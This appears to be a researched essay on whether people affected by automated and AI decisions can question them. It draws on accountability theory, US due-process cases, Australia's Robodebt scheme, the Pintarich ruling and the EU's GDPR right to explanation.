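# Whether affected people should be able to question AI decisions in dialogue

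## What it means to question a decision

Banks, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use AI systems to make decisions about people or to recommend decisions that staff then approve. The affected person, meaning the person a decision is about, usually did not choose the system and cannot see how it works. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that person should be able to question the decision and get an answer. They disagree partly because they use the same few words to mean different things, as the example of a refused loan shows.

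A woman who earns 900 euros a month applies for a loan. She has a stable job, but her credit record shows two recent defaults, meaning debts she failed to repay on time. The bank uses a credit-scoring model, a program that estimates from past borrowers' histories how likely a new one is to default. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone whose number is above a cut-off. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar applicant. In that example, the model's average output is 0.4. The low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3, and the steady job subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.6, a figure from another example in the paper, the bank would refuse the loan.

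*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides an idealized challenge to an AI decision into six steps. The affected person first learns of the decision, then asks for an explanation. They use the explanation and anything else they can find, such as a published audit of the system, to consider whether a challenge is worth making. If they go ahead, they argue that the decision should change. They then receive a reply, which may include a justification for the decision. Finally, someone rules on the argument, and either the decision stands or something changes, in the person's case or in the system.

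Diakopoulos adds that real challenges are messier, and that the tidy version assumes the applicant has the power to expect an answer. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. Organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the channels for complaint, defended the algorithm, withheld information, or conceded a little to buy time. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their collection cannot show how often ordinary loan applicants are stonewalled. It probably leaves such applicants out, because a challenge that ends when the bank ignores the first letter is unlikely to reach a newspaper or a court.

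### Being owed an answer

Answerability means more than being open to questions, and it is usually defined through accountability. The standard account, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an ombudsman or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

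Bovens connects the questioning stage with the word "answerability". According to Loi and Spielkamp's *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), answerability requires that one party be able and willing to reveal its reasons and that the other be entitled to request them. Bovens also says that the forum can dispute the answers it gets. If we define answerability by combining these points, the bank is answerable to the applicant if it must give her its reasons when she asks for them and respond to her objections.

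Bovens includes consequences in the definition of accountability because he thinks that without them, the actor only hands out information as it pleases. The possibility of consequences is enough, and they need not come from the forum itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get results. Similarly, a bank does not become accountable by publishing how its model works, since nobody in particular has to examine what it publishes. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI and also treats the possibility of sanctions as essential. He notes that work on accountable AI tends to focus on requests for information and skip the discussion that should follow, which is the part the applicant is missing.

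In this scheme, the actor in the loan case should be the bank, since a scoring model can't suffer consequences. The forum is harder to identify. Pi and colleagues give that role to affected people themselves, which seems to overstate their power. The applicant can question the bank and think badly of its replies, but her opinion does the bank very little harm. Unless a regulator, an ombudsman or a court backs her, she has at best answerability without the rest of accountability.

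### Explaining, justifying, arguing back

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and sends her the sum behind its decision, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1. The sum is an explanation, an account of how the bank reached the decision. She could understand every term and still think the refusal wrong, because the sum doesn't show that 0.6 is a sensible cutoff for lending. She would also need a justification, an argument that the decision is right under some rule or norm.

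Diakopoulos illustrates the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it with a bank that refuses a loan. The bank explains the refusal by saying that the applicant's debts are too large relative to her income. It justifies the refusal by adding that a loan on those terms would breach its responsible-lending policy and leave her with debt she cannot afford. She could challenge the explanation by arguing that the bank has her debts wrong, or accept the figures and challenge the justification by arguing that a norm of fair lending should override the policy.

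Tajouri and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they follow the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman in judging a justification by whether the recipient accepts it. Perelman meant reasoned acceptance, so acceptance won by deception would not count. The test is still risky, because people can be persuaded to accept a bad refusal. If we tie justification to the norm, as Diakopoulos does, we can still ask whether the bank is right after the applicant has accepted its decision.

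In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contestation from recourse. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was correct because she would probably not have repaid. She asks what to change about herself so that next time she would repay and the bank would lend. An applicant who contests the refusal says that she would have repaid, so the refusal was a mistake and the bank should reverse it without any change in her circumstances.

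Questioning a decision is easily confused with asking how to get a better one next time. Tajouri and colleagues suggest that a bank might tell a refused applicant to raise her monthly income by 100 euros, and they rate this as more helpful than a bare list of reasons. It is more helpful to someone who wants to qualify later, but it is useless to someone whose credit record contains another person's defaults, because it assumes that the bank was right to refuse her. A chatbot that answered every "why?" with this kind of advice could be very popular without correcting any wrong decisions.

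### Who answers and who rules

The system that refuses a loan need not be the one that answers the applicant's questions. A scoring model couldn't answer them, because it takes in a fixed list of facts and puts out a number, and the list doesn't include statements like "I was ill that year". A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in and produces text, so it can give a relevant response to that statement. A bank could use one to answer questions about its scoring model's decisions, or have one make the lending decision and then discuss it. In both cases the reply is newly generated and may not match what actually drove the decision, a problem that researchers have documented in language models.

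An official may also be unable to justify a decision adequately. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a personnel officer who ranks job candidates with software that she has had too little training to use. When someone asks for her reasons, she honestly answers that, in the time she had, the software's ranking looked like the fairest and most accurate method available. But she doesn't know that the software is unsuited to the post, and no reasonable person should be satisfied with her answer. Loi and Spielkamp add that if the public can demand answers from her but not from the software's developer, answerability exists only formally.

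Someone then has to rule on the objection. Tajouri and colleagues invent two exchanges that show why this ruling matters. In one, the applicant protests that her defaults came from a short illness and that she has repaid everything on time since. The system replies that the general rule may not hold in her case and offers a review. In the other, an applicant over the bank's debt limit of 45% of income points out that he has just found a permanent job. The bank replies that the limit protects borrowers from taking on too much debt and that it must treat everyone alike. Both replies engage civilly with the objection, but only the first reopens the decision, and even that does little for her if the reviewer cannot overturn the refusal. Diakopoulos, drawing on earlier work, writes that a human reviewer needs access to the reasons behind the output and the authority to act on them.

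*Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that separates answering questions about a decision from ruling on it. Its example is a real patient, Kathryn, whose hospital stopped her opioid medication because a risk-scoring system had counted her dogs' prescriptions as her own. The hospital was using another company's product, which drew on data from pharmacies, the state and other healthcare providers, and Kathryn had no way to make any of them answer to her. In the paper's scripted demonstration, a mediator chatbot gives her the reasons it has on file and relays questions it cannot handle. When she says that the prescription data is wrong, it connects her to a human representative, and the hospital checks the record and decides about the treatment. Because the good outcome was scripted, the demonstration is not evidence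 that a real hospital would behave so well, but a bank could copy its clear division between answering and deciding.

### Whether the bank owes her any of this

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the most developed philosophical argument for such a right. It treats a right as a constraint on decision-makers that must protect a weighty and widespread interest under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden. The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent oneself to those in charge, plan around their rules, and get their mistakes corrected. This interest is weightiest in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.

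Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing, of the kind that audits produce, is not an adequate substitute for stated reasons. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a number of low-skill jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that information. Most people do not have a parent with legal training. It often takes expertise to see that a factor in a decision is objectionable, and a stated reason gives a layperson somewhere to begin.

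This seems right as far as it goes, but it supports giving people reasons, not yet having a conversation with them. Vredenburgh thinks people are owed a high-level statement of the rules and the rationale for them. She rejects explanations tailored to each individual because they would burden decision-makers too much. Language models have since reduced part of that burden by making it easy to tailor the wording. But for a tailored explanation to be accurate, somebody still has to record how the decision was made, which she also counted as a burden.

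Other defenders care less about catching errors. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw holds that coercion without reasons "denies our moral agency and our political standing". On this view, the bank should give the applicant reasons even if she is certain to lose. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) relies on a related account by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people accept decisions when they have had a voice, neutral and respectful treatment, and an explanation they can understand. This is a little worrying, because if respectful treatment leads people to accept decisions, it can lead them to accept wrong ones too. To its credit, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also calls for impartial reconsideration, a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals and the rule changes that result.

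A register like that would also help people other than the one who appealed. If dozens of applicants with new permanent jobs run into the same debt limit, the limit itself may be wrong, and the bank may learn this only from their complaints. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque computer systems threaten to make this impossible. A bank is not a government, but Vredenburgh makes a similar point about private institutions: people have an interest in some say over the rules that shape their lives, and they cannot give useful input on those rules without knowing the reasons for them.

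The leading case against a right to explanation is Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), *No right to an explanation*. They argue that each of the most plausible versions of the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get what its defenders want. They grant that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but reply that such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want, and would evaluate the systems by their outcomes.

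Audits are one way to do that. In the classic design described by Kun, researchers send in pairs of testers who are alike except in one respect, such as ethnicity, and compare how they fare. The refused applicant sees only one decision, so she could question the bank at length and never discover a pattern of unequal treatment. But an auditor who compares groups would probably not notice that two defaults on her file belong to somebody else. How much the applicant's questions add therefore depends on how common such errors are, and on how many come to light only when the affected person hears the reasons. Whether they are rare is an empirical question, and Kathryn's dogs are one piece of evidence that they are not.

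Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) go further in *The Case Against Explainability*, arguing that explanations can do harm. They say that giving reasons in law improves the decision, helps people challenge it, respects the people involved, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Much of this happens because people take more care over a choice they will have to defend, and a model is not under that pressure. They conclude that what machine explanations do well is strengthen authority. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and they warn that language models can write convincing defences of wrong answers.

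The argument from pressure is weaker than it looks, because even if the model feels nothing, the staff who chose the cut-off might choose more carefully if they expected to defend it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that designers and deployers could be affected in this way, though they suspect the effect is small. The warning about fluency is harder to dismiss. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, had already worried that simplified accounts of a complex model mislead laypeople, who don't know where the simplification stops being accurate. But they drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers should build interactive explanations to make decisions easier to contest.

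Diakopoulos favours contestation too, but he denies that AI systems can or should referee disputes over their own decisions. In the loan case, for example, if the bank runs the scoring model again on the same file, it will get 0.8 again. The model cannot check whether the defaults are the applicant's, and the bank, not the model, sets the cut-off. A language model could at least take the objection into account, but if it had also refused the loan, it would be judging a challenge to its own decision. A machine could still answer the applicant, and a separate model might serve as judge, provided that its verdicts depended on the merits of her objection and not on her skill in arguing it.

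## The right to a hearing over welfare payments, and Robodebt

Long before AI, courts had to decide whether officials may take something away from people without hearing them first. Under a long-standing rule of administrative law, the law on how public bodies use their powers, an official who is about to decide against someone must generally tell that person what the case is and listen to the reply. Lawyers call this the right to be heard. But judges in England and Australia have declined to require officials to give reasons for every decision, so people there often depend on a statute that entitles them to ask for reasons.

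Welfare payments are a hard test for both, because the cases are numerous, the sums are small, and the people affected need the money soon. American judges worked out in some detail what a hearing over benefits must include and when it is worth the cost. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme later produced false debts for about four years, even though people who got the demands could reply, ask for a review and go to a tribunal.

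### Hearing people before the money stops

In 1968, a New York City caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified for welfare would first discuss it with them. If the doubts remained and a supervisor agreed, the city sent the recipient a letter giving its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send in a written statement. If that official sided with the staff, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could get a "fair hearing" only after the payments had stopped. There they could give evidence in person and question witnesses, and those who won received back pay. The rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but the authorities conceded that they did not meet these deadlines.

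Twenty recipients sued, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped. The majority relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Its main reason was that someone on welfare has almost nothing else to live on, so a mistaken cut-off leaves an eligible person without money for food and rent while the appeal is pending. The cut-off also weakens the appeal, because a person who has to find food every day has little time left to fight a bureaucracy.

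The city replied that it saved money by stopping payments as soon as it had grounds to, and that it also saved on hearings because most people never challenged the decision. The Court accepted that money paid to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing would probably never be recovered. But it thought an eligible person's need outweighed the expense, which it told the authorities to limit by holding hearings promptly.

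The city already let recipients respond in writing, but the Court found that this was not enough. It said that most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. Written statements were also a poor basis for judging whether somebody was telling the truth. The caseworker could not be trusted to present the recipient's side, because he or she had usually gathered the facts against them. The Court also said that a person who writes a letter cannot "mold his argument" to the issues the official seems to regard as important.

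This last point is an argument for dialogue itself, and it goes further than Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation. A recipient may know the rule and its rationale but still not know which of her facts the official doubts. In a conversation she can find out and answer that doubt. The Court limited the point in a footnote, which left open whether written submissions might be enough when nobody disputes the facts.

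The hearing need not resemble a trial, but the recipient must get notice of the reasons and be able to speak, present evidence, question adverse witnesses, and bring a lawyer if she can find one. The person who rules must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and must state the reasons for the outcome. A recipient could not usefully question an automated score, so the agency would have to send somebody who knew what data went into it and how it was calculated.

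Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the state would have to keep paying people whom its officials believed to be cheating, with no real prospect of getting the money back. He also predicted that agencies would protect themselves by investigating applicants exhaustively before paying them anything. That is a serious worry, because a right to a hearing before cut-off protects people who already receive benefits but may harm those still waiting for them.

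### The Mathews test

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received these since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to tell him that his disability seemed to have ended, and why. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency stopped his benefits anyway. He could have had a full hearing later, but people in his position waited more than a year for a decision, so he sued for the right to a hearing before benefits were stopped.

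The Court said that what due process requires depends on three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take

Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court reasoned that Eldridge was likely to be less desperate than someone on welfare. He might have savings or a working relative, or qualify for other aid. The risk of error also looked smaller, because these decisions rest mostly on medical reports, and doctors can put their findings in writing. The agency had told Eldridge its provisional view and its reasons, and it would have let his representative see the file. The Court said this let him focus his argument on the points that mattered. The justices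 still accepted that people should be able to address the decision-maker's actual doubts, but they thought letters could achieve this when the evidence was medical.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called the claim of limited hardship speculative. After the benefits stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the family had to sleep in one bed.

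The two sides also gave the Court very different figures for how often the agency was wrong. Those who wanted earlier hearings pointed out that 58.6% of the decisions people appealed after reconsideration were reversed. The government's figure was 3.3%. Both could be correct, because the two sides divided by different totals. The government divided by all terminations, including the many that nobody challenged, and left out the mistakes that the agency corrected on reconsideration, which typically took about two months. With those corrections included, the figure was 12.2%. If all these numbers describe the same pool of cases, only about 6% of terminations reached the appeal stage.

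The Court treated the figures as relevant but not decisive. People could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. The figures also cannot be read as error rates because the 58.6% covers only people who believed in their case enough to persist with it, and the 3.3% rests on the assumption that the agency was right to stop benefits for everyone who gave up.

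### What a hearing costs per mistake

Suppose an agency ends 10,000 people's benefits in a year, and 4% of these terminations, or 400, are wrong. If half of those 400 people ask for a hearing and 60% of them win, 120 people get their benefits back. Of the other 280, 200 never asked for a hearing and 80 asked and lost.

Suppose that one in ten of the 9,600 people who were no longer eligible also asks for a hearing, and that none of these 960 is reinstated by mistake. The agency then holds 1,160 hearings, and about 10% of them end in reversal. Those reversals make up 1.2% of all terminations. A welfare lawyer could quote the 10% and the agency could quote the 1.2%, without either knowing that 4% of the terminations were wrong.

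Suppose that a hearing costs $300 and the benefit is $1,000 a month. If payments stop at once and the winners get back pay, the hearings cost $348,000, or $2,900 for each mistake they correct. If payments continue until the hearing, and the wait is two months, the agency also pays $2,000 to each of the 960 ineligible people who asked for a hearing. If it recovers none of this money, the total rises by $1.92 million, and each corrected mistake costs $18,900. Payments to eligible people during the wait don't count as a cost, because the agency owed them the money anyway.

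| Version of the example | Hearings | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left | Cost per mistake corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments stop at once | 1,160 | 120 | 280 | $2,900 |
| Payments continue for two months | 1,160 | 120 | 280 | $18,900 |
| Payments continue, but only for two weeks | 1,160 | 120 | 280 | $6,900 |
| Payments continue for two months, and half of the ineligible people ask | 5,000 | 120 | 280 | $92,500 |
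| Payments continue for two months, and 80% of the eligible people ask | 1,280 | 192 | 208 | $12,000 |
| Payments continue for two months, and 40% of terminations are wrong | 2,600 | 1,200 | 2,800 | $1,650 |

Most of the cost of holding the hearing first comes from payments made during the wait, not from the hearing itself. Continuing the payments costs an extra $16,000 for each mistake corrected, and the main benefit is that 120 people don't spend two months without an income. That may well be worth $16,000 if they would otherwise lose their homes, but probably isn't if they have savings. The Court drew roughly this line between welfare and disability benefits.

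The answer also depends heavily on who asks for a hearing, which nobody can predict well. The *Mathews* majority expected most people to ask for one if their payments continued until it took place, and in the example this can make hearings extremely expensive. Prompt hearings, which the *Goldberg* majority recommended, greatly reduce the cost. A language model that held hearings immediately would save more by shortening the wait than by replacing a $300 official, provided that it judged arguments on their merits. Clearer letters and free advice would help by bringing in more of the people who have a good case.

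In the last row of the table, the agency is wrong 40% of the time, and hearings cost only $1,650 per mistake corrected. But even with hearings, 2,800 people don't get money the agency owes them, ten times as many as before. An agency with that record should find out why it is wrong so often. The Mathews test doesn't help with this, because it compares procedures for individual cases and doesn't evaluate the rule behind them.

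Mashaw, who holds that people are owed reasons as moral agents, objected in 1976 that the Court's factors also left out dignity. The table leaves it out too, so it shows no benefit from a hearing for the 80 people who asked for one and wrongly lost, even though someone listened to them.

### How averaging produced false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. It sought to recover benefit overpayments going back to 2010 from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The scheme used ordinary arithmetic and no machine learning, so its faults did not come from a model too complex to explain.

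The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes how the department took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights. The department then compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, it inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to provide evidence that they had not. If they did not provide it, the department demanded the money back.

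A student might, for example, earn nothing for 13 fortnights, report this correctly, and receive a benefit. In the other 13 fortnights she works full time for $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $400. The department would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight when she earned nothing. It would conclude that it had overpaid her by $300 each time and demand $3,900, although she owes nothing.

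Income averaging gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, explained that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

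The department had reason to know this before it began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones in 2014, and just over 95% of the amounts differed. Some of these people will still have owed money, but this is a terrible result for a method of calculating debts. In the same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

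The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they prepared the submission. It classed this as serious corrupt conduct.

### What recipients could ask, and whom

Officials had averaged income before Robodebt, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. A public body that claims a debt would normally have to show that the debt exists, but under Robodebt the department averaged a yearly total and treated the result as enough unless the recipient could show it was false.

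In practice, recipients had to find old payslips. The inquiry called it sheer unreasonableness to make people prove their earnings from as long as five years earlier, according to extracts from its report reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia. Nobody had told recipients at the time that they would need this proof. Officials had promoted the method partly because it would spare third parties some regulatory burden, but recipients had to do the work instead.

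A recipient could enter her earnings on a website, but this worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. She could also ask for an internal review. If that failed, she could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsidered government decisions, and she could complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

On paper this looks quite close to what *Goldberg* requires. People received notice, had a chance to respond before the department demanded money, and could take the matter to an impartial outsider. But they could only usefully discuss their own payslips. If the student had asked why the department thought she earned $1,000 in a fortnight when she wasn't working, it could truthfully have said only that it had no evidence about that fortnight and she had not proved otherwise.

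Many people did not get as far as asking questions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Under Robodebt, the department turned its inference into a debt when people did not respond, whereas people who stay silent in the invented example above only miss the chance to have a mistake corrected.

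The government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in 2022, and the Commission published its *Report* in 2023. Eureka Street's *Robodebt* gives the report's main figures. The department demanded money from 526,000 people who did not owe it, and the scheme, which was supposed to raise $1.7 billion, cost the government a net $565.2 million. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme took more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Commission concluded that people had been "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

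### Why winning at the tribunal changed so little

People who reached the tribunal had a good chance of winning. Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, told parliament as the responsible minister that the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016 onwards. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, found that the department could not lawfully enforce debts based on averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the inquiry's finding that the tribunal was not satisfied with averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in 114. The department kept using averaging even though it was losing about four cases in five.

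It could do so because a tribunal ruling could set aside the debt of the person who had appealed but did not bind the department in anyone else's case. The inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and went on averaging. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that a second look should come with remedies that fix the rule as well as the outcome, but the tribunal had the power to fix only outcomes.

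Losing quietly also suited the department. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on social security, but an appeal to the second level would have made the cases and the reasoning public. The department did not appeal against Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed. This looks bad, because an agency that believes in its method would normally want a higher body to confirm it. Accepting the losses also cost the department little money, since the 545 decisions amount to about one for every 700 people who paid.

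The rulings also did not reach the people who most needed to read them. Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews, in which her staff reconsidered people's debts. She told the inquiry that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, The New Daily reported.

The Ombudsman might have done better, since he could examine the whole scheme and question the rule, not just review one person's debt. But his office depended on the department for the facts. He investigated in early 2017 and concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled him.

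Correcting one person's case can even help keep a bad rule in force. When Madeleine Masterton challenged averaging in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero before the court could rule on the method. In *Goldberg*, most of the twenty recipients also got a hearing or had their benefits restored during the case, but the American justices still ruled on the procedure. Another Australian claimant, Deanna Amato, got further than Masterton when the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt, which it had calculated by averaging, was not valid. By then the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had advised that the practice did not comply with the law.

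The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone that same month. In 2020 it settled a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, and reduced the averaged debts to zero. SBS valued the settlement at $1.8 billion, most of it for repaying or cancelling unlawful debts. The compensation was much smaller, and more than half of the recipients got less than $300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

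The tribunal hearings spared some people from paying money they did not owe, and the rulings later helped the inquiry show that the department had had every chance to learn the truth. But a right to argue one's own case is a weak defence against a rule that is wrong for everybody, because those who win leave the dispute while the rule still applies to people less able to fight it.

### Whether an automated letter is a decision

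Robodebt recipients at least had a decision to appeal against, which isn't guaranteed when a computer is involved. Australian statutes give people a right to written reasons and judicial review for many federal decisions, but only if the law recognises that a decision has been made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three Federal Court judges considered whether a computer-generated letter counted as a decision.

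Pintarich owed tax and interest. In 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, which it said included the interest. After he paid, the tax office told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed the interest. An official had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had not seen the finished letter before it went out.

Two of the judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion. Since no official had made up his mind to waive the interest, there was no decision, whatever the letter appeared to mean. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automation, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it had presented to the public as its decision.

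The facts were unusual, as the majority pointed out, because the error was human and Pintarich wanted to keep the benefit of the letter, not overturn it. But on the majority's reasoning, if a system refuses someone's application and no official ever thinks about it, there may be no mental process and therefore nothing to review. People would then have the fewest rights where decisions were most fully automated, whereas European data protection law gives them extra rights in that situation. Kerr's view seems better for the people affected.

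Parliament can avoid the problem by statute. Social security law already allows computers to make decisions under the control of the department's head and treats those decisions as the head's own, which is why Robodebt recipients could go to the tribunal.

### Reform by late 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that people affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to review, and that departments should explain in plain language how the process works and release their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that a separate body have the power to audit such systems. The Commission proposed publishing the tribunal's first-level social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and setting up a system to bring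 important rulings to senior officials' attention. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response*, the government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, some only in principle.

The tribunal reforms came first, in October 2024, when Parliament replaced the old tribunal with one that must publish decisions involving a significant point of law. This directly addresses the secrecy that protected Robodebt, though publishing a ruling doesn't force a department to change its practice.

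The framework for automated decisions has taken longer. In 2024 parliament amended the Privacy Act so that, from 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people. These disclosures do not give anyone the reasons for a particular decision. In July 2026, three years after the inquiry reported, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the federal government was moving towards regulation under the Attorney-General. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (Carolino, 2026) also included the framework among the government's plans.

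Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, the bill would require federal agencies to assess the risks of automation, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and keep humans accountable for them. It would also prohibit unlawful automation and, with exceptions, automating decisions that call for discretion.

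Robodebt was already unlawful, and officials had received warnings about it, so a ban on unlawful automation would have added little. The duty to explain might have done more. If a student worked for only half the year and learns that the department divided her yearly income by 26, she can see at once what is wrong, and so can a journalist. As introduced, though, Chaney's bill was only a proposal from outside the government. Parliament can act quickly when it wants to, as it did that same month when it passed a law on payments to Robodebt's victims under a later settlement in about a week, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

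## The European right to an explanation, tested by a refused phone contract

In 2026, Kate Chaney proposed a duty to explain for Australian agencies. On one reading of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union has had such a duty since 2018, and it covers private companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about what this phrase requires, and got an authoritative answer only in 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

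### The refused contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because her credit was supposedly too poor. The company relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, described the case in its 2025 judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

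CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK a score and said it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court held that nobody could tell from this how the score was produced. It gave the agency two weeks to explain the logic or give adequate reasons why it couldn't.

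The agency sent nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough. Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that heard her appeal, pointed out that an enforcement office must carry out a judgment and has no power to excuse the agency from obeying it.

The Vienna court also thought it very likely that the agency had given a false account of CK's rating. The agency maintained that the rating showed her to be an especially good credit risk, but the phone company had turned her down because of a rating from the same agency.

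The court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. He said that CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts get the same value. He said the agency should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The list would probably have exposed other people's data, and the formula was what the agency most wanted to keep secret. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

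### The quarrel over whether the right existed

Scholars had been arguing about this since before the GDPR took effect, starting with Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016). They noted that Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions, calls for safeguards, and that Articles 13 and 14, which cover what organisations must tell people whose data they obtain, mention meaningful information about the logic involved. They thought the GDPR would in effect create a right to have an algorithm's decision explained, and that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions.

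Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017). They argued that the GDPR requires an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of why it reached a particular decision. The safeguards listed in Article 22(3) are human intervention and the chance to express one's view and contest the decision. Explanation appears only in recital 71. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, and they help to interpret it but are not binding. The European Parliament had wanted explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it out.

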